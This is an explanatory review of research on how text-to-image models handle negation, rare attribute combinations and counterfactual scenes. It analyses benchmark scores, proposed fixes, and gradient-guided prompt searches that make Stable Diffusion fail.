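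The human and automatic categories matched in only 42% of cases, with a kappa of 0.09. People and the graders appeared to agree more on whether the concept was still visible in the negated picture (87.3% for people and 85.3% for the graders), but Gautam and colleagues chose the cutoff for this comparison after looking at the results. The raters also disagreed with one another, and one group of three applied the scale inconsistently. The thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 were set by hand, and the category percentages depend heavily on them. Gautam and colleagues therefore present the scores as automatic measurements, not as estimates of what people would see.

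Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute numbers. On the same 1,200 pairs, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and the three open models averaged 0.027. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 3.3 times as high as the open models, while Midjourney v7 did no better than they did. People didn't rate any of the commercial systems' pictures, so nobody knows what success rate corresponds to a score of 0.09.

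For all three open models, opposites such as "dirty" for "clean" worked best and relations such as "not on the table" worked worst. The graders may be worse at recognising relations than objects, which would produce the same pattern.

The title's other finding, that models rarely invert a negation, is well supported but not very informative. Automatic labeling identified five inversions in about 456,000 cases, and people found three in 600. An inversion requires the model to leave out a tiger when told to draw one and to draw one when told not to. Current models rarely fail to draw a tiger when told to, so inversions would be rare no matter how badly the models handled negation.

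### Negated colours and positions

NegT2IBench, released a month earlier, tests prompts for objects that lack a given property. Each of its 4,800 prompts contains up to two positive statements about colour, material, relative size or position and up to two negated ones, such as "a non-red cup" or "the backpack is not above the parking meter". Unlike the De Morgan prompts in *MetaLogic*, these have no double negatives that cancel out.

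Every object in the prompt must appear. Otherwise a model could satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by drawing no bench at all. Elfatairy and colleagues also had a language model choose properties the object could plausibly have, because almost any picture satisfies "a cup that is not flying". The table shows the percentage of fully correct images for eight of the 11 configurations tested, all of them open models:

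| Model | One positive | One negated | Two positive | One of each | Two negated | Two of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 dev | 76.3 | 42.6 | 50.1 | 22.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| FLUX.2 klein | 72.8 | 29.0 | 49.0 | 20.0 | 14.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5 | 35.2 | 38.3 | 21.0 | 19.1 | 5.2 |
| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2 | 48.7 | 41.7 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 6.2 |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 66.2 | 44.7 | 41.2 | 26.2 | 25.1 | 8.4 |
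| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.9 | 47.5 | 29.3 | 17.8 | 23.8 | 3.8 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2 | 54.8 | 31.0 | 21.8 | 25.8 | 4.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1 | 44.1 | 7.3 | 9.7 | 14.0 | 0.5 |

Nine of the 11 models did worse with one negated statement than with one positive statement. Adding statements of either kind also lowered accuracy sharply. With two of each, the best model was right only 8.4% of the time.

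Colour shows the largest effect. Across all models, accuracy falls from 85.0% for prompts like "a red cup" to 31.3% for prompts like "a non-red cup". The benchmark uses ten colours, so a model that drew cups in random colours would avoid red 90% of the time. Mentioning a colour to exclude it apparently makes that colour more likely. But some objects have a usual colour, which a model might draw without any prompting. Elfatairy and colleagues suggest a control prompt that omits the colour, but leave it for future work.

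Front-and-behind relations seem to be an exception, with 41.7% of positive statements and 44.0% of negated ones passing. But in 55.5% of the negated statements that passed, the software had found no clear order in depth, which counts as a pass for "not in front of" and a failure for "in front of".

### Why the tests disagree

Among the three open models in T2I-NSI, FLUX.2 klein has the highest sensitivity, followed by Qwen-Image and then Stable Diffusion 3.5. Their order is reversed for accuracy on NegT2IBench's single negated statements, where FLUX.2 klein has the lowest accuracy of all 11 configurations.

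One reason is that T2I-NSI measures a difference and NegT2IBench measures success. The model that draws cups in random colours would usually succeed on "a non-red cup", but its T2I-NSI sensitivity would be about zero, because the prompt has no effect on the colour. The tests also negate different things. FLUX.2 klein's lead in T2I-NSI is largest for whole objects (0.051, against 0.019 and 0.017), which NegT2IBench never negates. Finally, the two tests used different versions of Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

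Janus-Pro-7B has the best accuracy on negated statements in NegT2IBench, but FLUX.2 dev may well respond more strongly to negation, measured by how much more often a property appears when requested than when forbidden. Adding a model's accuracy on one positive and one negated statement and subtracting 100 gives a minimum for this difference. The minimum is 76.3 + 42.6 − 100 = 18.9 points for FLUX.2 dev and 10.0 for Janus-Pro-7B.

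NegT2IBench includes no commercial systems, but *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* tested the two that did best in T2I-NSI. It used 200 prompts made from templates and 62 that people had typed for their own purposes. A VLM judge checked whether the forbidden thing appeared:

| Model | Template prompts | Users' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 2% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 12% | 38% |
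| Ideogram 3 | 8% | 55% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 34% | 69% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 43% | 70% |
| Qwen-Image | 64% | 72% |

Differences between the prompts help explain how a failure rate of 2% is compatible with a sensitivity of 0.093. A typical template asks for a bathroom with "no horse anywhere in the scene". Bathrooms rarely contain horses, so the model only has to avoid adding one. Users mostly ruled out part of the subject, with phrases such as "faceless" or "without laces", which require the model to draw something differently from usual. T2I-NSI contains many of these harder prompts, and its graders also compress the scores into a narrower range.

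The users' prompts are probably the best guide to everyday performance, although 62 images per model leave a margin of error of about 12 points. The judge was also somewhat too strict. A human check lowered the average failure rate across the study's eight models from 60% to 51%. Both leading systems date from 2025, and these tests don't cover their successors.

### Attempts at a repair

Since CLIP saw few negated captions in training, an obvious remedy is to train it on more of them. *Know "No" Better* did this and produced an encoder called NegationCLIP. When Elfatairy and colleagues put NegationCLIP into Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy on NegT2IBench rose from 14.5% to 14.9%, which is within the margin of error. The two versions also used different guidance weights (9.0 and 7.5), so the comparison is imperfect.

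The encoder may not have been the main problem, because the information about the negation reached the image model, which mostly failed to use it. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* describes a simple classifier that used only the encoder's vector for the object's name to tell whether the prompt asked for the object or excluded it. The classifier was right 95% to 100% of the time with four encoders, including two versions of CLIP. Qwen-Image's encoder is a vision-language model that can also answer questions. For every negated prompt in the test, it correctly answered that the excluded object should not be visible, but Qwen-Image still drew the object in 64% of the images.

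Rewriting the prompt works better if the rewriter deletes the unwanted word. Ideogram's rewriter did so for 95% of the template prompts, and the failure rates of five open models fell from 34–64% to 7–11%. Qwen's rewriter usually kept the word in a sentence such as "no keyboard is present", which helped four of the models but raised Qwen-Image's failure rate from 64% to 81%. Deleting the word suits the prompt for the horse in the bathroom, but it would probably fail for the bakery without bread, because a model asked for "a bakery" is likely to draw bread.

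Park and colleagues' method, DeRO, edits the encoder's output instead. For "a bakery without bread", a language model writes one set of prompts that feature bread and another that describe a suitable scene without it, such as an empty bakery interior. The program finds the main direction that the vectors in each set share, then computes:

new vector = *R*(*K*(*x*)) + *K*(*R*(*x*))

Here *x* is the original vector, *K* keeps only the part along the bread-free direction, and *R* removes the part along the bread direction. Because *K* keeps a single direction, the result is a mixture of only those two directions and loses most of the original prompt's detail. DeRO therefore resembles prompt rewriting, since the language model's examples largely determine the new vector.

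On 480 negated prompts, DeRO raised the average TIFA score from 0.460 to 0.595 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.661 to 0.842 for FLUX.1. The method from *Normalized Attention Guidance* steers the image model away from a negative prompt. It scored lower than DeRO overall on FLUX.1, at 0.826, but higher on prompts with "no" (0.942 against 0.802). In a 32-person study of how well images matched the prompt, DeRO had a preference score of 0.54, compared with 0.35 for that method and 0.12 for the unmodified model.

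The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper's other experiments give different scores for the same complete method. In one, the method scores 0.648 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.556 with FLUX.1. The FLUX.1 score is lower than the one unmodified FLUX.1 got in the main test. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that the results depend on the quality of the language model's example prompts.

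## Unlikely combinations and scenes that contradict experience

A model that draws bread in "a bakery without bread" is following its learned prior, its tendency to draw things as they usually appear. The prior also interferes with prompts that don't mention anything to leave out. "A hairless sheep" consists of common words in a simple order, but nearly every sheep in the training pictures has wool. (The ending "-less" is a mild form of negation, but "a furry frog" causes similar trouble without one.)

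### Early tests on DALL-E 2

*A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022) tested the model on 14 deliberately difficult prompts soon after OpenAI released it, generating ten images for each. Five prompts produced at least one fully correct image, but none produced ten correct images.

DALL-E 2 usually drew the right things but failed to combine them correctly. For "Paying for a quarter-sized pizza with a pizza-sized quarter", every picture contained a pizza and a coin, but the coin was never the size of a pizza. Another prompt described a donkey and an octopus holding opposite ends of a rope while a cat jumped over it. All ten images contained the donkey, the cat, the rope and some many-legged creature, but none showed more than one of the relations correctly. The model also failed on an ordinary scene, an old man talking to his parents, because it never drew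 the parents as older than he was.

These prompts combine improbable content with complicated sentences, so the failures can't be attributed to either one alone. A model that fails ten times in a row could also still have a true success rate of up to about 26%. Leading systems have since become much better at depicting relations between objects. Later tests mostly use simpler sentences, which makes the effect of improbable content easier to see.

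### How a learned prior overrides a request

*Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as an indirect contradiction. In "hairless sheep", "hairless" contradicts the wool that the model associates with sheep, not "sheep" itself.

A diffusion model works from coarse to fine. In the first steps, when the image is almost pure noise, the model sets the background, pose and rough outline. For a prompt such as "a hairless sheep", that probably means a thick, rounded body in a field. The word "hairless" can have little effect until the model adds surface texture. By then the image already has the outline of a woolly animal, and later steps rarely undo earlier ones.

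Huberman and colleagues observed this by looking at the network's estimates during generation. With the prompt "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", the first few steps produced a night sky with a moon, which stayed in the picture. When they began with a prompt for a dog and a bird and then switched to the wolf and the bat, the scene stayed in daylight.

They also mapped which parts of a picture each word affected. "Howling" affected the wolf's mouth and also the moon, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. In "a woman writing with a dart", both "writing" and "dart" affected the area around the hand, but "writing" had the stronger effect, and the model failed to replace the pen with a dart.

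As with unfamiliar words, stronger guidance doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the estimate for one pixel is 0.20 without a prompt, 0.30 for "a sheep" and 0.32 for "a hairless sheep". With a guidance weight of 5, "sheep" adds 5 × 0.10 = 0.50 and "hairless" only 5 × 0.02 = 0.10. A higher weight would increase both in the same proportion.

The prior can also affect a picture's style. FLUX.1 dev normally produces realistic images, but it often turned improbable prompts, such as a kangaroo delivering mail on a bicycle, into cartoons, even when the prompt asked for photorealism. Most pictures of such scenes are presumably drawings, so the model associates improbable subjects with a drawn style.

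### Three collections of unlikely prompts

| Benchmark | Prompts | How researchers chose them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| RareBench | 320 | Objects with unusual attributes, 40 prompts in each of eight categories | A smiling rose |
| ContraBench | 40 | ChatGPT proposed prompts and people filtered them | A zebra climbing a tree |
| Whoops-Hard | 100 | The hardest of the 500 prompts in Whoops!, an earlier collection | A butterfly in a bee's hive |

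*Rare-to-Frequent* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced RareBench. Five of its eight categories cover a single object with an unusual property, shape, texture, action or combination of these, and the other three cover several objects. The other two benchmarks come from Huberman and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to grade each image from 1 to 5. They averaged the grades over three seeds and multiplied by 20, so scores range from 20 to 100.

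Some prompts in these collections don't contradict experience. ContraBench includes "A house with a circular door", and Whoops-Hard includes "Lionel Messi playing tennis". "A tower with two hands" could be an ordinary clock tower. Other prompts ask for a specific number of something, such as four claws on a crab, and a VLM judge may miss such details. Huberman and colleagues don't explain how they measured difficulty when choosing the Whoops-Hard prompts. If they chose prompts on which particular models had failed, those models' low scores partly reflect the selection.

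### Starting with a more common phrase

If the early steps cause the trouble, one remedy is to start with an easier prompt. Park and colleagues tested this with flower-patterned animals. Stable Diffusion 3 did worse as the animals became rarer in LAION-400M. Using "flower-patterned bear" for a few early steps and then switching to the real prompt improved the results considerably.

Their method, R2F, automates the substitution. A language model finds the unlikely combination and replaces the noun with one that suits the attribute. "A hairless sheep" might become "a hairless cat", since hairless cats appear in plenty of photographs. The sampling program then alternates between the two prompts from step to step before finishing with the original. The language model also rates how much fine detail the concept needs, from 1 to 5. The substitute is in use for about the first tenth of the steps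 at level 1, and for the first four-fifths at level 5.

A simplified mathematical model shows why this could work. Suppose two numbers describe a picture. One measures the attribute, with 0 for completely hairless, and the other measures the animal, with 0 for a sheep and 10 for a cat. Correct pictures of hairless sheep cluster around (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. The model draws hairless cats properly, so those pictures cluster around (0, 10) with the same spread. For hairless sheep, its pictures have the right average but a standard deviation of 20 on the attribute, because it has so few examples. The distance between the model's pictures and the correct ones is:

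distance² = sum of (difference in averages)² + sum of (difference in standard deviations)²

With the original prompt alone, the distance is 20 − 1 = 19. A mixture weighted 80% toward the sheep prompt and 20% toward the cat prompt has an average of 2 on the animal scale and a standard deviation of about 2.2 on the attribute, so the distance falls to about √(2² + 1.2²) = 2.3. The pictures become slightly cat-like but much more reliably hairless.

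This calculation assumes that the model is uncertain about the attribute but right on average. A learned prior is more like a bias, because the model confidently draws wool. If its pictures cluster around (10, 0) with a standard deviation of 1, the distance is 10, and the best mixture with the cat prompt lowers it only to 7.1. Substitution still helps, but much less than in Park and colleagues' example.

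Huberman and colleagues instead use up to three prompts in succession, choosing the early ones to match the shape and layout of the final picture. For "A dragon is blowing water", their method starts with "A dragon blowing white smoke" and switches prompts at step 3 of 50. For the sheep, a pig in a field might be a better start than a hairless cat, because its size and outline are closer.

| Model and method | Whoops-Hard | ContraBench |
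|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | 44.3 | 57.2 |
| FLUX.1 dev with successive prompts | 62.1 | 66.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 55.7 | 57.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 with R2F | 57.1 | 59.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 with successive prompts | 64.4 | 65.3 |

FLUX.1 dev improves a lot on Whoops-Hard, but its average grade is still 3.1 out of 5. In the instructions to GPT-4o, a grade of 3 means the main subjects are present but important attributes or actions are missing or wrong.

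GPT-4o both wrote the substitute prompts and graded the images, which could have favoured the method. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, also wrote useful substitutes, with scores of 59.5 and 61.2 for FLUX.1 dev. In a study with 61 people, the new method's images matched the prompt better than plain FLUX.1 dev's in 81% of comparisons and better than R2F's in 75%.

Unsuitable substitutes caused 63% of the remaining failures, and a third came from things the image model couldn't draw anyway, such as a compass with the wrong letters. The method also didn't help with a glove that should have had six fingers. It made almost no difference on ordinary prompts, where the score went from 93.5 to 93.1.

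### Amplifying the unusual word

CI-Diff, from July 2026, uses a more direct approach. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, add a second difference to the guidance formula:

new estimate = guided estimate + *s* × (estimate for "a hairless sheep" − estimate for "a sheep")

The extra term isolates the contribution of "hairless". In the earlier example, with *s* = 5, it adds 5 × (0.32 − 0.30) = 0.10, which doubles the word's effect without strengthening "sheep". If *s* is too high, the object loses its shape, as when an octopus became a blur at *s* = 9.

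To prevent this, CI-Diff also generates a picture from the ordinary prompt and uses its outline to guide most of the remaining steps. This suits a marble octopus, which should have the shape of an octopus, but it could work against a hairless sheep, because the outline would come from a sheep with wool.

Jiang and colleagues scored the images with a language model and with human ratings. These are averages over RareBench's eight categories:

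| Model and method | Automatic score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 65.0 | 71.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL with CI-Diff | 71.3 | 76.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 73.6 | 75.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 with R2F | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 79.1 | 78.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with CI-Diff | 88.4 | 90.9 |

R2F raises the automatic score by 1.5 points in this comparison, far below the "up to" 28.1 points that Park and colleagues report. The small average combines a rise for unusual textures, from 62.0 to 76.5, with drops for unusual shapes, from 87.5 to 79.5, and for relations, from 72.0 to 63.0. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the substitute leaves unwanted traces. For example, using "a bearded person" in place of "a bearded apple" may distort the apple. Researchers tend to find smaller gains for a rival's method than its inventors did, so the true gain may lie between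 the two figures.

The same caution applies to CI-Diff's gains until another group tests the method. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from isolating the unusual word. Jiang and colleagues also tested a version that subtracts the estimate for an empty prompt instead of the one for "a sheep", which turns the extra term into ordinary guidance with a higher weight. This version still beat plain Stable Diffusion 3.5, though by less than the full method did.

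Other fixes adjust the substitution as the model generates the image. *ADAPT* (2026) uses the model's attention to different words to schedule the prompts, and found that substitutes written by GPT-4o worked better than human-written ones. *Score Replacement with Bounded Deviation for Rare Prompt Generation* (2025) also adjusts the timing of the switch to suit the prompt.

*RADIANCE* (Ni, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the unfinished picture with two reference images after every step, one of the object and one of the attribute. If the attribute is fading early on, the program strengthens it and suppresses the object, and it does the reverse if the object is fading. It aims for balance because a picture can resemble both references and still be wrong. For instance, a request for a butterfly-shaped bowl can produce a normal bowl next to a butterfly.

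### One shape in one place

A picture can be unusual without being surreal. In *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models*, Vemishetty and Arora (2025) asked models for a single white square, circle or triangle on a black background, in a specified position such as the top left corner.

The researchers had GPT-4o describe 9,216 simple drawings. Three versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 and two of Janus Pro then generated images from the descriptions, and GPT-4o identified the shape in each image and which quarter contained its centre. The researchers calculated F1 scores, which penalise both wrong and missed answers and equal 1 for a perfect result.

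On the original drawings, GPT-4o scored 1.0 for shape and 0.95 for position. The best Stable Diffusion scores were 0.96 for shape but 0.41 for position. Janus Pro scored 0.5 for position. Choosing one of the four quarters at random would give about 0.25.

GPT-4o had to answer "other" for the position whenever it didn't detect a complete shape, so a square cut off by the edge counted as a position error. Such cropping can't explain most of the failures at the highest resolution, where the models scored around 0.9 for shape. A likelier reason is that photographers and designers seldom leave a frame empty except for a small square in one corner. The scene is possible and easy to imagine, but it's unlike most captioned pictures.

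Lower resolution made the results worse, even though the pictures contain almost no detail. At 256 by 256 pixels, no version of Stable Diffusion reached a score of 0.7 for shape. The models came out in 2024 and early 2025, so the exact scores are a poor guide to current systems.

### Changing the laws of nature

*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* introduces CF-World, a June 2026 benchmark of prompts for scenes governed by altered laws. The title refers to Bertrand Russell's story of a turkey that expects food whenever the farmer appears, until the farmer comes to kill it. The benchmark is meant to test whether image models can work out the consequences of a new rule or only repeat what they have seen.

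The benchmark has 1,092 scenarios from physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology, with three prompts for each. A scenario about the sheep might look like this:

- **Factual.** "A sheep stands in a field."
- **Altered law with its result.** "In a world where animals grow no hair, a sheep stands in a field, its bare pink skin showing."
- **Altered law alone.** "In a world where animals grow no hair, a sheep stands in a field."

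In one of the real scenarios, a person wades into a swimming pool where the water has infinitely strong surface tension. The person should be walking on the water, but most models drew them in it.

Gemini-3-Pro wrote the scenarios from principles taught in middle school. Five of the researchers reviewed 3,000 candidates and kept the 36.4% that at least two of them approved. Most rejected scenarios had an unclear visual result or a problem with the logic.

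Gemini-3-Pro also wrote the questions for scoring each image. They cover image quality (with a total weight of 1 to 3), whether the main subject follows the rule (12 to 16) and whether the rest of the scene is consistent with it (7 to 9). A judge marks each question from 0 to 1, and the raw score is:

raw score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights

Suppose the weights are 2, 14 and 8. If a model draws a beautiful woolly sheep despite the altered law, it gets full marks for quality and zero for the other two criteria, so the score is 2/24, or 0.08. If the sheep is bare but a woolly one stands behind it, the marks might be 1, 1 and 0.5, for a score of 20/24, or 0.83.

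There is one further rule. If the factual image in a scenario scores below 0.5, both counterfactual scores become zero. Two judges, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B, graded the images separately. The table shows eight of the 14 image models, with Gemini's average first and Qwen's second:

| Image model | Factual | Law with result | Law alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.67 / 0.59 |
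| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.74 / 0.66 | 0.56 / 0.50 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.73 / 0.63 | 0.61 / 0.51 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.48 / 0.42 | 0.29 / 0.26 |
| BAGEL with reasoning | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.26 / 0.30 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 / 0.83 | 0.38 / 0.35 | 0.23 / 0.24 |
| BAGEL | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.15 / 0.16 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.69 / 0.80 | 0.21 / 0.30 | 0.11 / 0.21 |

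Every model scores lower on counterfactual prompts than on factual ones, and the open models' scores drop much more than the commercial models'. Models that score high on factual prompts mostly score high on counterfactual ones too. The study nevertheless claims that a better understanding of the ordinary world can hurt a model on counterfactual prompts, because Qwen-Image beats FLUX.2 dev on factual prompts but loses to it on counterfactual ones. That reversal appears only with the Qwen judge.

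### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

The judges received different instructions for the two kinds of prompt. For factual images, Qwen was told to be "objective and balanced" and could give a high score despite minor flaws. For counterfactual images, it was told to be "strict, adversarial", look for flaws and mark any ambiguity harshly. The researchers chose this stricter wording because Qwen had been giving high scores to images that looked normal. The change may have corrected a real bias, but it makes the two sets of scores harder to compare.

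Gemini's instructions for factual and counterfactual images were much closer to each other. A factual image earned full marks if it conveyed the main idea, and a zero only if it was completely unrelated. For counterfactual images, Gemini was told to act as an "analytical" evaluator, accept minor faults, and give a zero only if the image failed the instruction completely or reverted to normal physics. The two sets of instructions still differed slightly, because an image with the right subject but the wrong physics could receive a zero only under the counterfactual instructions.

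Averaged over the 14 models, the gap between factual prompts and prompts that state the altered result is 0.40 with Qwen as the judge and 0.35 with Gemini. The harsh wording of Qwen's instructions therefore can't explain most of the gap. It may matter more for the commercial systems, whose average gap is 0.28 with Qwen and 0.18 with Gemini. But the judges are different models, so this difference may not be due only to their instructions.

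The zeroing rule also widens the gap, especially for weaker models. The study doesn't report how many scenarios the rule affected, but we can estimate its effect roughly. Suppose passing factual images score 0.95 on average and failing ones score 0.20. Qwen-Image's factual score of 0.80 would then mean that it failed 20% of the scenarios. If its zeroed counterfactual images were as good as the others, its counterfactual score without the rule would be 0.38 / 0.80, or about 0.48, and the gap would shrink from 0.42 to 0.32. For Nano Banana Pro, the same calculation raises the counterfactual score only from 0.76 to 0.78.

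The researchers chose the threshold of 0.5 by comparing it with human judgments of 150 factual images, where it correctly separated recognisable subjects from missing or distorted ones 94% of the time. This supports using the threshold to test the factual image, but doesn't show that the counterfactual image from the same scenario should score zero.

As a partial check on the judges, two members of the research team answered the same questions about 1,000 images, half from Nano Banana Pro and half from FLUX.2 dev, without knowing which model had made them. Their agreement with each other was 0.85, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more. Agreement with the human average was 0.71 for Gemini and 0.76 for Qwen. The lowest agreement was 0.58, for Gemini on prompts that state the altered result.

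The study doesn't report the average human score for each kind of prompt, so the gaps can't be checked directly against human ratings. Gemini's scores were mostly within 0.125 of the human ones. If Gemini had scored factual images 0.125 too high and counterfactual ones 0.125 too low, the gap would be 0.25 too wide. That could explain all of Nano Banana Pro's gap of 0.17, but not FLUX.2 dev's gap of 0.35. Such a consistent bias is unlikely, because the differences between Gemini and the human raters were most often close to zero. The open models' difficulty with altered laws is therefore real, although it is probably smaller than the table suggests. The leading systems probably do worse on counterfactual prompts too, but how much worse is uncertain.

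Comparing the two counterfactual prompts avoids both problems, because the judges had the same instructions for each and the zeroing rule removed the same scenarios from both averages. Gemini scored Nano Banana Pro 12% lower and Qwen-Image 39% lower when the prompt left out the result. This is the study's best evidence that working out a consequence is harder than drawing one the prompt describes.

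Reasoning before drawing seems to help. In five runs with different seeds, BAGEL averaged 0.17 on prompts with the law alone, and a version that reasons first scored 0.29. Commercial systems may also work out the result in words before they draw, through prompt rewriting or a built-in language model, so some of their lead may come from better reasoning about the text rather than a weaker visual prior.

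### Three experiments on the cause

The researchers then tried to find out why the models fail, using the ten open models and the Qwen judge. These are the average scores:

| Experiment | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a rule to simple symbols | 0.38 (true rule) | 0.33 (altered rule) |
| Combining two things | 0.97 (common pair) | 0.85 (rare pair) |
| Replacing names with descriptions | 0.38 (descriptions) | 0.35 (original names) |

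In the first experiment, 198 prompts applied 33 rules to abstract symbols, so the models didn't have to draw anything complicated. One altered rule, for example, made gravity point sideways. The models did almost as badly with true rules as with altered ones. Qwen-Image scored 0.40 with both, and FLUX.2 dev scored 0.53 and 0.52. The researchers interpret the low scores as a failure of counterfactual reasoning, but these models have trouble following a stated rule whether or not it contradicts experience.

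The second experiment removed the need for reasoning and compared common pairs of things with 113 pairs that seldom appear together. The average was 12% lower for the unlikely pairs, about the same relative drop as in the first experiment (13%), but from a much higher starting level. Models from 2025 can usually manage an unlikely combination if the prompt plainly describes it. This doesn't support the study's conclusion that models remain "deeply entangled" in familiar patterns.

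In the third experiment, the researchers replaced names with descriptions in the part of the prompt that states the altered result. In a prompt for a hairless sheep, for example, "sheep" might become "a bleating farm animal with hooves". If the word "sheep" leads models to draw wool, avoiding it should help. All ten models improved, but the average gain was only 0.04. FLUX.2 dev gained the most, at 0.09. Several others gained 0.01 or 0.02, no more than the variation between seeds. A description also gives the model more detail about what to draw, and that alone could explain a small improvement.

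The results don't show the difference the study claims between diffusion models and unified models, which handle text and images in one network. The study argues that names trigger the prior in diffusion models, whereas the associations in unified models are deeper and rephrasing doesn't affect them. But Show-o2, a unified model, had the second-largest gain at 0.06, while Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5, both diffusion models, gained only 0.02.

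### Counterfactual images that people rejected

In October, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* how many of their counterfactual images people had judged usable. They needed pictures with one odd feature to test vision-language models, so they used Google's Gemini to edit normal pictures, for example by changing an animal's number of legs or turning an octagonal stop sign into a diamond. Two people then answered a question about each image without knowing the intended answer. An image passed only if both gave that answer and found no serious fault in its quality.

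| What the edit changed | Candidates | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs | 302 | 110 | 36.4% |
| Position relative to another object | 208 | 80 | 38.5% |
| Direction an object faces | 158 | 80 | 50.6% |
| Colour of an animal | 135 | 120 | 88.9% |
| Shape of a traffic sign | 133 | 120 | 90.2% |
| Total | 936 | 510 | 54.5% |

Gemini was far more reliable with colours than with the number of legs, although a green flamingo contradicts experience as much as a three-legged peacock does. The weak results for position are similar to the case of the white squares that ended up in the wrong corner. Performance on unlikely prompts evidently depends a great deal on what the model has to change, and a single score for "counterfactual" prompts hides this.

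Some of the rejected images were blurred, ambiguous or visibly edited, so not every rejection shows a prior overriding an instruction. Wang and colleagues also give no rejection rate for edits that keep a scene ordinary. Four of the five accepted totals exactly fill the study's quota of images per answer, so a few of the rejected images may have been surplus. Gemini also started from a picture of the normal scene each time, which may have made the change easier or harder than generating the scene from text alone.

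## Searching for prompts that make a model fail

Benchmarks such as RareBench fix their prompts in advance. A program can instead start with a prompt that a model handles well and alter the wording until the picture goes wrong. This can uncover failures that researchers would not have thought of, but it gives a very different kind of evidence from a benchmark score.

### Sampling and searching

Random sampling estimates a model's average performance, while searching looks for its worst case. Suppose that one in every 1,000 possible edits to a prompt ruins the picture. A tester who tries 100 edits at random has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and would rightly conclude that failures are uncommon. A search program might find a damaging edit in a few minutes, which would prove that the model can fail. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the model is safe, because a better search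 might find a failure.

Most early studies of robustness tried to expose flaws with elaborate attacks, according to a survey, *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024). An example of the sampling approach is *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), which applied a range of natural changes to prompts and compared CLIPScores before and after:

robustness = 1 − |original score − altered score| / original score

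A fall in the score from 0.30 to 0.27 gives a robustness of 90%, and so does a rise from 0.30 to 0.33, because the formula counts any change as a loss. CLIPScore tends to understate drops, so a model with 90% robustness can still fail on many prompts.

### Using gradients to choose words

A program with access to a model's parameters can search for failing prompts more effectively than by guessing. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, used this access to attack an early version of Stable Diffusion. Their program kept the noun that named the subject and replaced or added other words until a CLIP classifier no longer recognised the subject in the picture.

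A gradient shows how much a tiny change in each input number would raise or lower the output. Words can't change by tiny amounts, but a program can mix the vectors that represent them in any proportion. For each position in the prompt that may change, the program stores a score for every word in the vocabulary and converts the scores into proportions. If the proportions are 0.9 for "feather" and 0.1 for "magician", the image model receives 0.9 times the "feather" vector plus 0.1 times the "magician" vector.

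The program generates a picture from this mixture and calculates a margin:

margin = classifier's score for the right subject − its highest score for any other subject

The program then works backwards through the classifier and the image model to find which words would reduce the margin, raises their scores, and repeats the process 100 times. Some randomness in the proportions keeps it from settling on one word too early. Two penalties discourage sentences to which a language model assigns low probability and sentences whose meaning seems far from the original. Finally, the program draws 100 candidate prompts from the learned proportions, this time using whole words.

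Du and colleagues did this for 1,000 kinds of object. The short prompts had the form "A photo of a …", and GPT-4 wrote the long ones, which described the object in up to 77 tokens.

| Prompts | Success with random edits | Success with guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 79.2% | 91.1% |
| Long | 41.4% | 81.2% |

The success rate is the share of the 1,000 objects for which an attack worked, and an attack appears to count as working if just one of an object's 100 candidates fails. If every candidate had the same independent chance of failing, a 2.4% chance would produce a success rate of 91.1%, and a 1.6% chance would produce 79.2%. Objects differ, so the true average must be higher, but it can't be calculated from these success rates. The study also gives no rate for unaltered prompts, some of which would surely fail at least once in 100 attempts.

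The gradients matter more for long prompts, where random edits usually leave enough of the description intact for the model to succeed. But the random edits were also smaller, producing long prompts with an average similarity of 0.94 to the originals, compared with 0.84 for the guided search. Some of the search's advantage may therefore come from changing more of the text. Its success rate on long prompts also depended on the number of rounds of adjustment, falling from 81.2% with 100 rounds to 67.2% with 150.

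### How the pictures went wrong

The subject was missing from some pictures. When the program changed "peak" to "peafowl" in a description of a mountain, Stable Diffusion drew the bird and no mountain. Du and colleagues then encoded a short prompt for each subject separately and joined the two sets of vectors, so that neither word could influence the other inside the encoder. The mountain still almost disappeared, which suggests that the conflict arose in the image model.

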